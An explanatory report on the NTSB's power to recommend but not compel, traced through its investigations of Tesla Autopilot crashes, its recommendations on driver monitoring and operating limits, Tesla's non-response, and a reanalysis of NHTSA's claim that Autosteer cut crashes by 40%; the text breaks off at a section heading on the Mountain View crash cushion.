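# Safety investigators who can recommend but not compel: crashes of partly automated cars and proposed AI incident bodies

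## What the NTSB can and cannot do

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends ways to prevent more. Nobody has to follow its recommendations. Since 2016 the board has investigated several crashes in which a car was controlling its own steering and speed while the human driver remained responsible for watching the road. It has recommended changes to car makers and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Several proposals for investigators of artificial intelligence (AI) incidents copy both the board's methods and its lack of power to compel changes.

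Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation and separated it from the department in 1974. The president nominates the five members who head it, and the Senate confirms them. The NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025 and an annual appropriation of about $145 million. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected accidents on roads, railways, water and pipelines. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the NTSB says it has no authority to regulate equipment, personnel or operations, or to start enforcement action.

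The NTSB can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testimony, and the courts can enforce them. A subpoena can force a company to hand over the data from a crashed car, but the NTSB has no power to make the company change anything, including how it builds the next car.

### From the crash to the probable cause

Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, which covers transportation, the NTSB must investigate every civil aircraft accident but chooses which highway crashes to investigate. The NTSB reports in *The Investigative Process* that it has about 1,200 aviation cases a year and about 60 in all other modes combined, so a car crash gets a full investigation only when the board expects the lessons to apply well beyond the one road. State police conduct their own inquiry at the same time. The board's investigation has priority over any other federal one, except that the FBI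 takes the lead if the Attorney General concludes that someone may have caused the accident through an intentional crime. NHTSA can still open its own investigation of the same crash, but it must give the NTSB the results.

The board has broad powers over evidence. Investigators may enter the crash site, inspect any related record, including electronic ones, and examine or test the vehicle. The board alone decides how to run a test and who may watch it. In May 2024 Congress amended the U.S. Code to let the board require a manufacturer, its suppliers or its parent company to supply recorded information about the accident, whatever the board needs to read that information, and design or performance data for the board's own simulations. The means of reading the information matter for modern cars because some logs can be decoded only by the car's maker. The board did not have this express authority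 when it investigated the crashes of 2016 to 2019, and relied on its older general powers and the companies' cooperation.

If a company refuses to cooperate, the board can subpoena witnesses or evidence anywhere in the United States. Under the U.S. Code, it may then ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena, and the court may punish continued defiance as contempt. The board may also publish trade secrets to protect health and safety, after giving the owner notice and a chance to comment. But the NTSB has almost no penalties of its own. The fines in its part of the Code concern aviation, with a base statutory maximum of $1,000 for each day of a violation. *Title 49* also lets the board sue to enforce certain provisions, which concern matters such as aircraft investigations and wreckage. Neither the fines nor these provisions cover ignoring a recommendation.

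In practice, companies give the board much of its technical help voluntarily. The company that wrote a car's software has most of the knowledge about how it behaves, so the NTSB admits that company to the investigation as a party. A party is an organisation whose employees, activities or products had some part in the accident and which can provide qualified technical staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a right to this status. The NTSB's investigator-in-charge decides whether to admit anyone else, and the board can suspend or revoke the status of a party that withholds information or disobeys instructions. A party's representative may not hold a legal position or represent claimants or insurers.

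When a company is a party to an investigation, its staff must follow the NTSB's directions, pass on what they learn, and not release investigative information before the board does unless the investigator approves. If the company reviews the accident internally, it must tell the investigator and share the findings. In exchange, it sees evidence early and may circulate that evidence internally to address a hazard, provided it tells the investigator about any planned improvement before making it. A manufacturer can therefore fix a hazard a year or more before the board recommends anything. A company that loses party status loses this early access but must still answer subpoenas.

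According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties help to establish the facts and check the factual reports for accuracy, but take no part in the analysis or the writing. They may submit their own proposed findings, cause and recommendations, which go into the public docket, the file of factual material that the board releases for each investigation. A weakness of this arrangement is that the firm whose product may be at fault helps to assemble the evidence about it. In *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a lawyer and pilot complains that manufacturers get access and a say while pilots and their families rarely become parties. The docket partly addresses this weakness by letting outsiders compare what a manufacturer argued with what the board concluded, but only after the parties have had the material for months.

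The board sometimes also holds an investigative hearing, where witnesses testify under oath and only NTSB staff, board members and the parties may question them. The NTSB says the transcript typically goes into the docket.

The process is slow. NTSB (2023), a presentation on crash investigations, gives a timeline of about eight months to the technical review, in which the parties go over the factual reports, one year to the release of the docket, and up to two years to the board meeting. The NTSB's *Highway Accident* gives a similar 12 to 24 months for a final report, with a preliminary report of bare facts several weeks after the crash. Since 2024, the board has had to explain itself to congressional committees when a report takes more than two years, and to update them every 90 days until it finishes. Two years may be tolerable for an aircraft part that stays in service for decades, but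 a car maker can replace its driving software many times in that period, and the board may end up voting on a version that few cars still run.

At the end of an investigation, staff draft a report with a probable cause. Office directors approve most of these reports. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), they approved 1,418 that year, nearly all about aviation, while the board members adopted 18. The prominent cases go to the members, who deliberate and vote in a public meeting in Washington where parties and families may not address them. Other federal agencies can help establish the facts, but the law bars them from taking part in the decision about cause, so NHTSA has no say in a finding that criticises it. Under the regulations, NTSB investigations are "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties" and do not determine anyone's rights, liability or blame.

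### Recommendations and replies

A safety recommendation is a numbered, published request to a named recipient. In H-17-42, for example, H stands for highway and 17 for 2017. The board addresses each recommendation to whoever it thinks is best able to act, which may be a regulator, a manufacturer, a state or a trade association. It can issue recommendations before the final report, and it marks them as urgent when delay could lead to deaths.

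What happens after the NTSB makes a recommendation depends on who receives it. Section 1135 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to say in writing whether the department intends to adopt the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse it. The Secretary must include a proposed timetable for whatever the department intends to adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. This duty covers recommendations to NHTSA, the car regulator, because NHTSA is part of the department. The Secretary can fully satisfy the duty by refusing with detailed reasons. For airline recommendations, the Secretary must also report every year on those the department has refused or not yet finished carrying out. Section 1135 requires no such annual report for cars.

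Section 1135 does not even require companies to reply to the NTSB's recommendations. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks every recipient to answer within 90 days, or 30 for an urgent recommendation, and to send an update at least once a year after that. It acknowledges, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment."

The board then gives each reply a response classification, which it publishes and revises as circumstances change. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the classifications roughly as follows.

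| Classification | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, Await Response | The board has issued the recommendation and has no reply yet |
| Open, Response Received | A reply has arrived, but the board members have not approved an evaluation of it |
| Open, Acceptable Response | The recipient plans an action that would comply once complete |
| Open, Acceptable Alternate Response | The recipient plans something different that would meet the same objective |
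| Open, Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly, and the board wants it to think again |
| Closed, Acceptable Action | The recipient has done what the board asked |
| Closed, Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has met the objective in another way |
| Closed, Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient has done more than the board asked |
| Closed, Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees and the board sees no point in further argument, or the recipient has missed the time limits |
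| Closed, Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied |
| Closed, Reconsidered | The recipient has convinced the board, for instance that the action would not work, or had complied already |
| Closed, No Longer Applicable | Events have overtaken the recommendation |
| Closed, Superseded | A newer recommendation has replaced this one |

The NTSB's status labels can mislead. "Closed" means that the board has closed its file, though the hazard may be unchanged. "Open, Acceptable Response" records a promise to act. *Safety Recommendations*, published by the NTSB, acknowledges that closing a recommendation usually takes several years, so a recipient can hold that status for a long time. Across all modes since 1967, the board counts 82% of its closed recommendations as implemented, a figure that excludes those still open. An unfavourable classification carries no fine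 and triggers no legal process, but it puts a refusal on the public record under the recipient's name, where journalists, legislators and the regulator can find it.

### What NHTSA can compel

NHTSA has regulatory powers that the NTSB lacks. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum performance for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and state its requirements in objective terms. The agency must consult the public before adopting a standard, and manufacturers can challenge it in court. A standard on a new technology can take years.

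NHTSA can act faster against a particular vehicle. It may open a defect investigation into cars already on the road even if they meet every standard, because the legal test is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Investigators usually begin with a preliminary evaluation and move to a deeper engineering analysis if the problem looks real. Most manufacturers agree to a recall before the agency reaches a formal decision. If a manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order the recall after hearing the company's side, and the dispute may then go to court. A recall obliges the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the defect free of charge, which in modern cars may only require a software update sent over a mobile connection.

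The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can also order companies to answer questions and produce documents. It used this authority to issue the Standing General Order of 2021, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Companies that violate these orders can face civil penalties, which can exceed $100 million for a related series of violations.

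US car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. The company declares that a model meets all applicable standards, attaches a label and starts selling. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA approves an aircraft's design before it carries passengers. If no standard covers a feature, a car maker has nothing to certify about it, and NHTSA's main tool is its defect power, which applies once the cars are on the road. So when the NTSB makes a recommendation about a new driving feature, the manufacturer does not need any further official approval.

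### Why keep the investigator away from the enforcer

Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1974, reasoning that no agency could properly do this work unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other" agency. The department sets safety rules and runs parts of the transport system, so an honest account of an accident may well find fault with it. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the board traced the cause to Boeing's failures in training, guidance and oversight at the factory. It also named ineffective surveillance by the FAA, which is part of the department, as a contributing factor.

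A second argument is that engineers may explain a failure more freely to someone who wants to understand it than to someone who may fine their employer for it. Section 1154 of the U.S. Code supports this candour by barring the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages over the events it describes. In Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech., a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

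A company that speaks frankly to the NTSB still takes some risk. Party representatives sign a statement acknowledging that facts from an investigation may eventually be used in litigation. The bar in section 1154 covers only damages suits, and NHTSA can read a report as soon as it is published. It is hard to know how much more candid the arrangement makes companies, since nobody can count the admissions that engineers would have withheld from an enforcer. The rule also prevents a bereaved family from putting the board's conclusions before a jury, which removes one of the pressures that might otherwise push a company to act.

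Because the NTSB only makes recommendations, it does not have to draft a workable rule, weigh the rule's costs to industry or defend it in court. It can therefore recommend what it thinks safest, including measures that a regulator would hesitate to propose. But the regulator can then readily decline on the grounds that a recommendation is unworkable, too expensive or hard to defend in court.

The NTSB can be right about a hazard and propose a fix that works, yet be unable to stop a manufacturer from selling cars without it. It can publicise the manufacturer's refusal, repeat the recommendation after the next crash, testify to Congress or ask NHTSA to step in. Each of these depends on somebody else deciding to use a power that the board does not have.

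### Levels of automation and the driver's part

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 by how the system and the human divide the work. At Level 2, or partial automation, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions and the human may look away, but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 system does not need a human to take over within its set conditions, and if something goes wrong, it stops the car safely by itself. Levels 2 and 3 therefore differ more in who is responsible for noticing danger than in how well the car drives, since the driver of a Level 2 car must keep watching even if it has driven smoothly for hours.

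An automated system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. For example, it might be limited to divided motorways without cross traffic, in clear weather and below a certain speed. A manufacturer can enforce these limits in software, so that the system cannot be switched on elsewhere, or only describe them in the owner's manual and trust the driver to follow them. A Level 4 car must have the limits built in, because there is no driver to apply them. A Level 2 system can use either approach, and the choice between them became one of the main disputes between the NTSB and Tesla.

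A driver monitoring system checks whether the driver is paying attention. The simpler kind senses small forces on the steering wheel and assumes that a driver holding the wheel is also watching the road. This is a weak proxy for attention, because someone can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. Camera systems track the driver's head and eyes, which is a better measure, although a driver can look straight ahead without paying attention. Both kinds give warnings when they detect inattention, and may slow the car if the driver does not respond. Designers choose how long the system waits before the first warning, and at motorway speed a car travels about 30 metres during each second of that delay.

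Driver monitoring is meant to prevent overreliance, in which a driver trusts the automation beyond its abilities and stops supervising it. The better a Level 2 system usually performs, the stronger the temptation, because drivers learn from hundreds of uneventful trips that nothing happens when their attention wanders. When the system misses something, the same driver has to notice, understand and act within seconds. One can treat overreliance either as misuse, in which case the driver caused the crash and the warning in the manual was enough, or as a foreseeable response to the product, in which case the manufacturer should have designed for it.

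## The 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, and the first recommendations

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Ohio, was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. A truck coming the other way turned left across his side of the road. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car hit the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath it. The impact sheared off the roof and killed him.

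The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017, HAR-17/02) reconstructs the trip, with much of it based on the car's logs. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, during which the system detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and went on to sound a chime six times. Each time, Brown touched the wheel for a few seconds, which was enough to restart the warning timer, so the second, louder chime never sounded. This pattern doesn't fit the account in New Equipment Digest, which wrote that he had allegedly ignored the seven warnings.

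One minute and 51 seconds before the impact, Brown raised the cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. It was his last recorded action. The day was clear and the road was straight, with a crest about 1,130 feet before the junction. At Brown's speed, that gave the drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, and the NTSB concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash.

The car's emergency braking did not help because Tesla had designed it for rear-end crashes. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the system braked only when the camera and the radar both detected an obstacle. The camera recognised vehicles using a large set of images of their rears, and the radar was meant to detect vehicles moving along the same line as the car, not across it. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about their systems and found that none were designed to brake for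 crossing traffic, so on roads with junctions only the driver could be relied on to avoid a turning truck.

The investigation depended heavily on Tesla. The car had no standard event data recorder, and no commercially available tool could read its logs. Tesla, a party to the investigation, downloaded the data and supplied 53 variables covering the 42 hours before the crash. The board concluded that nobody could independently verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement. The investigation also started late. The board learned of the crash only when NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 28 June, and the truck was back in service by the time the board's team set out on 13 July. The truck driver refused an interview, so investigators subpoenaed his phone records and found no sign that he was using the phone when he turned.

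### What a hand on the wheel measures

Autopilot monitored the driver by measuring torque, or twisting force, on the steering wheel, and the weight of a resting hand was enough to register. The NTSB called this "a poor surrogate means" of measuring engagement, because driving is mainly a visual task.

The timing of the warnings made this worse. Above 45 mph, the software in Brown's car waited between one and five minutes before the first warning, depending on conditions such as whether a vehicle was ahead. At 45 mph or below, it gave no warning unless the car was taking a fairly sharp curve. Brown once went nearly six minutes, or about six miles at 65 mph, without the system detecting his hands. A United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in 2018, would require a warning after 15 seconds and make the system switch itself off after a minute.

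Shorter intervals would have made Brown touch the wheel more often without making him look at the road. Cadillac was already tracking the driver's head instead, using an infrared camera on the steering column of its 2018 CT6. The board also cited research from the 1990s onwards showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks that require passive vigilance. It could not establish what Brown was doing instead of watching the road. Investigators found no evidence that he was using his phone or a laptop, but their examination of the phone and one laptop was inconclusive because the devices were damaged.

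### How the board divided the causes

The board found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's failure to react because he was inattentive "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It said Autopilot's design contributed to that overreliance by allowing Brown to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The board did not treat the system's failure to detect the truck as a malfunction, because Tesla had not designed it to detect crossing traffic.

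The NTSB does not assign blame, but readers usually look for it in a probable cause, and they could draw different conclusions about who was at fault from this one. Lowy (2017) reported in the first sentence of *Investigators fault driver in Tesla Autopilot crash* that Autopilot's design limitations "played a major role", although the headline blamed the driver. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that human error and "the lack of sufficient system safeguards" had together led to a collision that should not have happened. The Florida Highway Patrol cited the truck driver for failing to yield, a noncriminal traffic violation. The truck driver had traces of marijuana in his blood, but the board could not tell whether it had impaired him.

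Board member Christopher Hart went further in a concurring statement, which Sumwalt joined. Hart argued that Tesla had introduced automation because it could, without enough thought for how people would use it. He wrote that airline pilots know an autopilot leaves them with a crucial job, but that ordinary drivers may take the name "Autopilot" to mean they can stop paying attention. NHTSA had considered the name outside the scope of its own investigation.

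### The recommendations

The board adopted the report on 12 September 2017 with seven new recommendations. In six of them, the board asked the government or manufacturers to change something about automated driving.

| Number | Recipient | What the NTSB asked for |
|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand an automated system's part in a crash, including the vehicle's control status and the frequency and duration of control actions |
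| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a method to verify that Level 2 cars have safeguards limiting the automation to the conditions for which the maker designed it |
| H-17-39 | NHTSA | Use the H-17-37 definitions as a benchmark for new automated vehicles, and make the data readily available to at least the NTSB and NHTSA |
| H-17-40 | NHTSA | Define a standard reporting format, and require makers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with the automation on |
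| H-17-41 | Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo | Build in safeguards that limit the automation to the conditions for which the maker designed it |
| H-17-42 | The same six makers | Sense the driver's engagement more effectively, and alert a driver who is not engaged |

In its seventh recommendation, H-17-43, the board asked two trade associations to tell their members why limits on use matter. It also repeated two recommendations from 2013 about radio links between vehicles. Such links might have warned both drivers.

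Several of these recommendations depended on someone else acting first. NHTSA could not use the data definitions in H-17-39 until the Department of Transportation had written them under H-17-37. H-17-38 would have created an official check on the manufacturers' safeguards, and without it the board had to rely on what each company told it. NHTSA eventually replied to H-17-38 that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method", according to the NTSB's (2021) comments on a later NHTSA proposal. On the day the board adopted its report, the department released new voluntary guidance on automated driving.

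The two recommendations to manufacturers describe results but not how to achieve them. H-17-42 does not specify a camera, a maximum delay before the first warning, or any measurable level of performance. This freedom makes sense for a new technology, but it also let a company present almost any plausible improvement as compliance.

### Who decides where the system may run

Tesla rejected the principle behind H-17-41, arguing that limits based on an operational design domain do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is suitable to use. Tesla had a reasonable case. The driver of a Level 2 car must by definition watch the road, and can see roadworks or a cyclist that no map contains. Drivers make the same choice with ordinary cruise control. The federal policy of September 2016 had also applied design domains mainly to Levels 3 to 5, and NHTSA wrote that Autopilot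 drivers were responsible for deciding when the road type and other conditions were appropriate.

The NTSB thought a Level 2 system needed limits on where it runs at least as much as a more automated one, because it can handle fewer situations. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on "highways and limited-access roads". The company could have enforced this limit, since its software used satellite positioning, commercial road data and speed signs to identify the type of road, and already capped the cruising speed on some roads. Even so, a driver could switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were clear enough.

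Hart objected to relying on the manual because very few owners read it, and those who do may forget it or want to test what the car can do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, had likewise told NHTSA that driving automation should enforce its own limits rather than leave this to users.

The board had the better argument about whether Tesla could impose limits, but it is less clear that H-17-41 would have saved Brown. Highway 27A has a central median but also junctions and private driveways. Tesla's software classed it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed Autosteer for highways with a central divider and clear lane markings, and by that definition Brown was on a suitable road when he died. The NTSB preferred a narrower definition that covered only limited-access roads, which have no crossing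 traffic. Hart acknowledged that the manual was ambiguous, since the road "is arguably a highway".

In H-17-41, the NTSB asked makers to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for, and let the makers define those conditions. If Tesla had enforced its broader definition, the software would not have run on State Road 24, an undivided two-lane road where Brown had set his cruising speed for almost 29 minutes earlier in the trip, but it would still have run at the junction where he crashed.

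### Five replies and one silence

The NTSB's *New Safety Recommendations* contains the letters the board sent on 28 September 2017. The board asked each recipient to respond within 90 days. The letter to Tesla went to its vice president of business development.

By August 2019 every manufacturer except Tesla had replied. Consumer Reports listed the five that had as Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), they had explained their current systems and their efforts to reduce misuse, including possible improvements to driver monitoring. The board classified recommendation H-17-42 as "Open, Acceptable Response" for all five, but it was still "Open, Await Response" for Tesla nearly two years after the letter.

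The other five companies earned their rating by explaining what they were doing and considering, and the board had no independent check on whether their drivers paid more attention as a result. The ratings also do not show that the five had better technology. In its Williston report, the board had listed cars from all five that also measured steering-wheel torque, among them an Audi from Volkswagen and an Infiniti from Nissan.

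Tesla had changed its product without writing to the board. In September 2016, it sent its cars a software update known as version 8, which began to time warnings partly by the type of road. On a divided road above 45 mph, the first warning came after three minutes without hands on the wheel if there was a vehicle ahead, and after two minutes if there was not. A driver who received three warnings in one trip lost the use of Autopilot for the rest of it. However, the update still relied on steering-wheel torque to detect the driver's hands, and it allowed ten minutes without hands between 8 and 45 mph on preferred roads. The update could not have been a response to the recommendations, which came a year later, but Tesla released it while both federal investigations were under way.

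NTSB spokesman Chris O'Neil said in Transport Topics' *Tesla to Face Fresh Autopilot Scrutiny After Company Snubs NTSB* that Tesla had not formally corresponded with the officials who track recommendations. "It's not the norm," he said, since most recipients answer within 90 days. Tesla had supplied the crash data as a party to the investigation, so its silence began when the board moved from collecting facts to asking for changes. In October 2021, the board's next chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that Tesla was still the only maker that had not officially responded, according to IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over 'Inaction' on Safety Upgrades* (2021). The board reclassified some of its old recommendations in 2026.

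### NHTSA finds no defect

NHTSA closed its own investigation of the crash, preliminary evaluation PE16-007, on 19 January 2017, almost eight months before the board adopted its report. The evaluation covered 43,781 Model S and Model X cars. On a test track, a Tesla and a comparable Mercedes avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's emergency braking was in line with the industry's state of the art.

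Driver misuse was a harder question, because US courts have held that foreseeable misuse by owners can amount to a safety defect. NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had thought about drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or used the system on unsuitable roads, and NHTSA accepted that the safeguards they built had dealt with the unreasonable risk. The agency called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", and Brown's appeared to be one of these. It identified no defect and closed the case, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed.

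NHTSA and the NTSB examined the same steering-wheel sensor and warnings. NHTSA took them as evidence that Tesla had planned for inattentive drivers, while the NTSB took the mere 25 seconds in which the sensor detected Brown's hands on the wheel as evidence that the plan did not work. The agencies were partly answering different questions, since NHTSA must decide whether a risk is unreasonable enough to justify a recall, and the NTSB only has to find what would have prevented the crash. For Tesla, this meant that the only agency able to force a recall had closed its investigation before the NTSB recommended anything. NHTSA later investigated Autopilot again, and Tesla recalled cars over it in 2023.

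### The claim of 40% fewer crashes

NHTSA's closing report also stated that the crash rate of Tesla's cars "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Musk repeated the sentence on Twitter. Electrek gave the underlying rates as 1.3 crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.8 after, counting only crashes in which an airbag deployed. NHTSA did not publish the numbers of crashes and miles behind these rates.

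Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistical consultancy in Maryland, requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017. It sued in June and received the data in November 2018, 641 days after its request. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), its paper on the data, lists 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 crashes in 235.9 million miles after it. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles, so NHTSA had done the division correctly.

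Many owners received Autosteer as a software update after they had bought the car. Dividing such a car's mileage into miles driven before and after the update requires an odometer reading at installation, which Tesla's data did not include for most of the cars.

| Mileage data available | Cars | Before Autosteer | After Autosteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading at installation | 5,714 | 32 crashes, 42.0 million miles | 64 crashes, 52.8 million miles |
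| One reading before installation and a later one after it | 8,881 | 36 crashes, 22.7 million miles | 45 crashes, 63.2 million miles |
| A reading after installation but none before | 14,260 | 15 crashes, 0 miles | 46 crashes, 78.4 million miles |
| No reading near installation, so NHTSA apparently assumed the car was sold with Autosteer | 14,791 | 3 crashes, 0 miles | 32 crashes, 41.5 million miles |
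| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 crashes, 64.8 million miles | 192 crashes, 235.9 million miles |

NHTSA in effect counted missing mileage as zero. Of the 86 crashes before Autosteer was installed, 18 involved cars for which it counted no miles from that period, which inflated the earlier crash rate. Excluding only those 18 crashes lowers that rate from 1.33 to 1.05 and reduces the improvement from 39% to 22%.

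The 8,881 cars with separate mileage readings before and after Autosteer was installed create a larger uncertainty. Their owners drove 2.6 times as many miles between the two readings as NHTSA counted before Autosteer, and NHTSA left all of those miles out. The crash rate for these cars fell by about 77% if every installation came at the start of the gap, but rose by about 60% if every installation came at the end. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the missing miles were concentrated among cars with little recorded driving before Autosteer, so leaving them out again exaggerated the earlier crash rate.

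Only the 5,714 cars with an exact reading allow a complete comparison. Their crash rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. In a regression that adjusted for mileage, the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after installation, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 3.8.

The data that Tesla gave NHTSA cannot show whether Autosteer made its cars safer or more dangerous, so this 59% rise should not replace NHTSA's 40% fall. The 5,714 cars are 13% of the total and may not be typical. The regression also implied that cars driven further were less likely to crash, an odd result that casts doubt on the data, and the consultancy wrote that it could not judge how trustworthy the data were. Both calculations leave out cars scrapped before Autosteer arrived. Neither compares the cars with Teslas that never had Autopilot, or separates the effect of Autosteer from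 that of automatic emergency braking, which Tesla had introduced earlier. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance claims, found 13% fewer collision claims when Autopilot was enabled but no significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

NHTSA was already calling its assessment "cursory" by May 2018, and in response to the reanalysis it told Autocar that it was reviewing the findings with interest. In Claims Journal (2019), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, described an overworked agency whose "back of the envelope calculation" had probably taken on more significance than anyone intended.

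Even with perfect odometer readings, NHTSA's rates could not have measured how safely the cars drove on Autopilot, because they covered every mile travelled, whether the system was on or off. Measuring that would take a count of the miles driven with Autopilot on. In September 2017, the NTSB had recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report this count (H-17-40).

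## Tesla crashes of 2018 and 2019 and the repeated recommendations

The NTSB's 90-day deadline for replies to its Williston letters passed at the end of December 2017. On 22 January 2018, another Tesla on Autopilot drove into a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. Two fatal crashes followed, at Mountain View, California, in March 2018 and at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. In all three crashes, the driver did nothing to avoid the collision, and the NTSB again found overreliance on the automation.

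### Culver City: a parked fire engine

In the Culver City crash, a 2014 Tesla Model S was following a large SUV or pickup in the carpool lane of Interstate 405. A fire engine attending an earlier crash was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. The vehicle ahead moved right to go around it, but the Tesla stayed in the lane, sped up and hit the fire engine at 31 mph. The fire engine was empty, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

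The NTSB found that the Tesla was travelling at about 21 mph until the vehicle ahead changed lanes, three to four seconds before the impact. With nothing left to follow, the cruise control accelerated the car towards 80 mph, the speed the driver had set about five minutes earlier. The car detected a stationary object and sounded a warning 0.49 seconds before it hit, but the automatic emergency braking never activated. Tesla's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake in this situation, especially above 50 mph, but the driver told investigators that he had not read it. Other makers' cars had similar trouble, and several models did badly in the European car-rating programme's tests of approaching stationary vehicles.

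The driver said he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone, which his phone records could neither confirm nor rule out. Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds. It did not detect them in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. The software was not yet due to warn him, because between 8 and 25 mph on a divided highway it allowed ten minutes without detecting hands before giving a warning. By August 2019 Tesla had cut that wait to two minutes, which would probably have produced a warning before the crash.

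The board determined that the probable cause was the driver's inattention and overreliance, an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving, and his use of the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Recommendation H-17-42, on sensing the driver's engagement, applied directly to the crash, but H-17-41, on limiting where the system runs, did not, because Tesla considered divided highways like Interstate 405 suitable for Autopilot. Tesla told Fortune (2019) in response that owners had driven billions of miles on Autopilot and that its quarterly data showed drivers using it were safer than those driving without assistance.

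### Mountain View: a highway barrier

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving his 2017 Model X to work on US Highway 101 on the morning of 23 March 2018. In Mountain View, the far-left lane leaves the highway for another road, and a paved triangle called a gore area separates it from the lane Huang was using, with a concrete barrier at the far end. Autopilot steered the car into the gore area, where it hit the end of the barrier at about 71 mph. Bystanders pulled Huang out before the battery fire engulfed the car, but he died in hospital.

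The NTSB reconstructed the approach from a memory card in the car. The timeline below combines the board's news release, as reprinted by the workplace safety magazine ISHN, with *NTSB Investigations Addressing ADAS Technologies*, a presentation by an NTSB official (Poland, 2022).

| Time before impact | Distance to the barrier's end | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 seconds | 748 feet | Followed another vehicle, 84 feet ahead, at 64 mph |
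| 5.9 seconds | 560 feet | Steered left towards the gore, with no hands detected from here on |
| 3.9 seconds | 375 feet | Lost track of the vehicle ahead and began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75 mph |
| 0 seconds | 0 feet | Hit the barrier's end at 70.8 mph |

The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. Poland attributed the steering error to poor lane markings on the right side of the gore, which the sensors failed to recognise. The car then sped up because, as in Culver City, it no longer had a vehicle to follow and did not recognise the obstacle ahead.

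A game was active in the foreground on Huang's phone during the trip. He had reason to be careful at this spot, because his car had veered towards the same barrier before, as Fortune (2020) reported from the board's findings. According to the board's preliminary report, as described by techyes, the car detected his hands on the steering wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds before the crash, a far larger share of the time than in Joshua Brown's car. If Huang was playing the game during that minute, the car's sensor counted him as attentive for more than half of it even though he was distracted.

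In its probable cause, the NTSB first cited Autopilot for steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations". It then cited Huang's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on the automation. The board named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. Autopilot had steered the car out of a safe path and towards an obstacle, whereas at Williston and Culver City it had failed to react to an obstacle already in the car's path.

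#### The collapsed crash cushion

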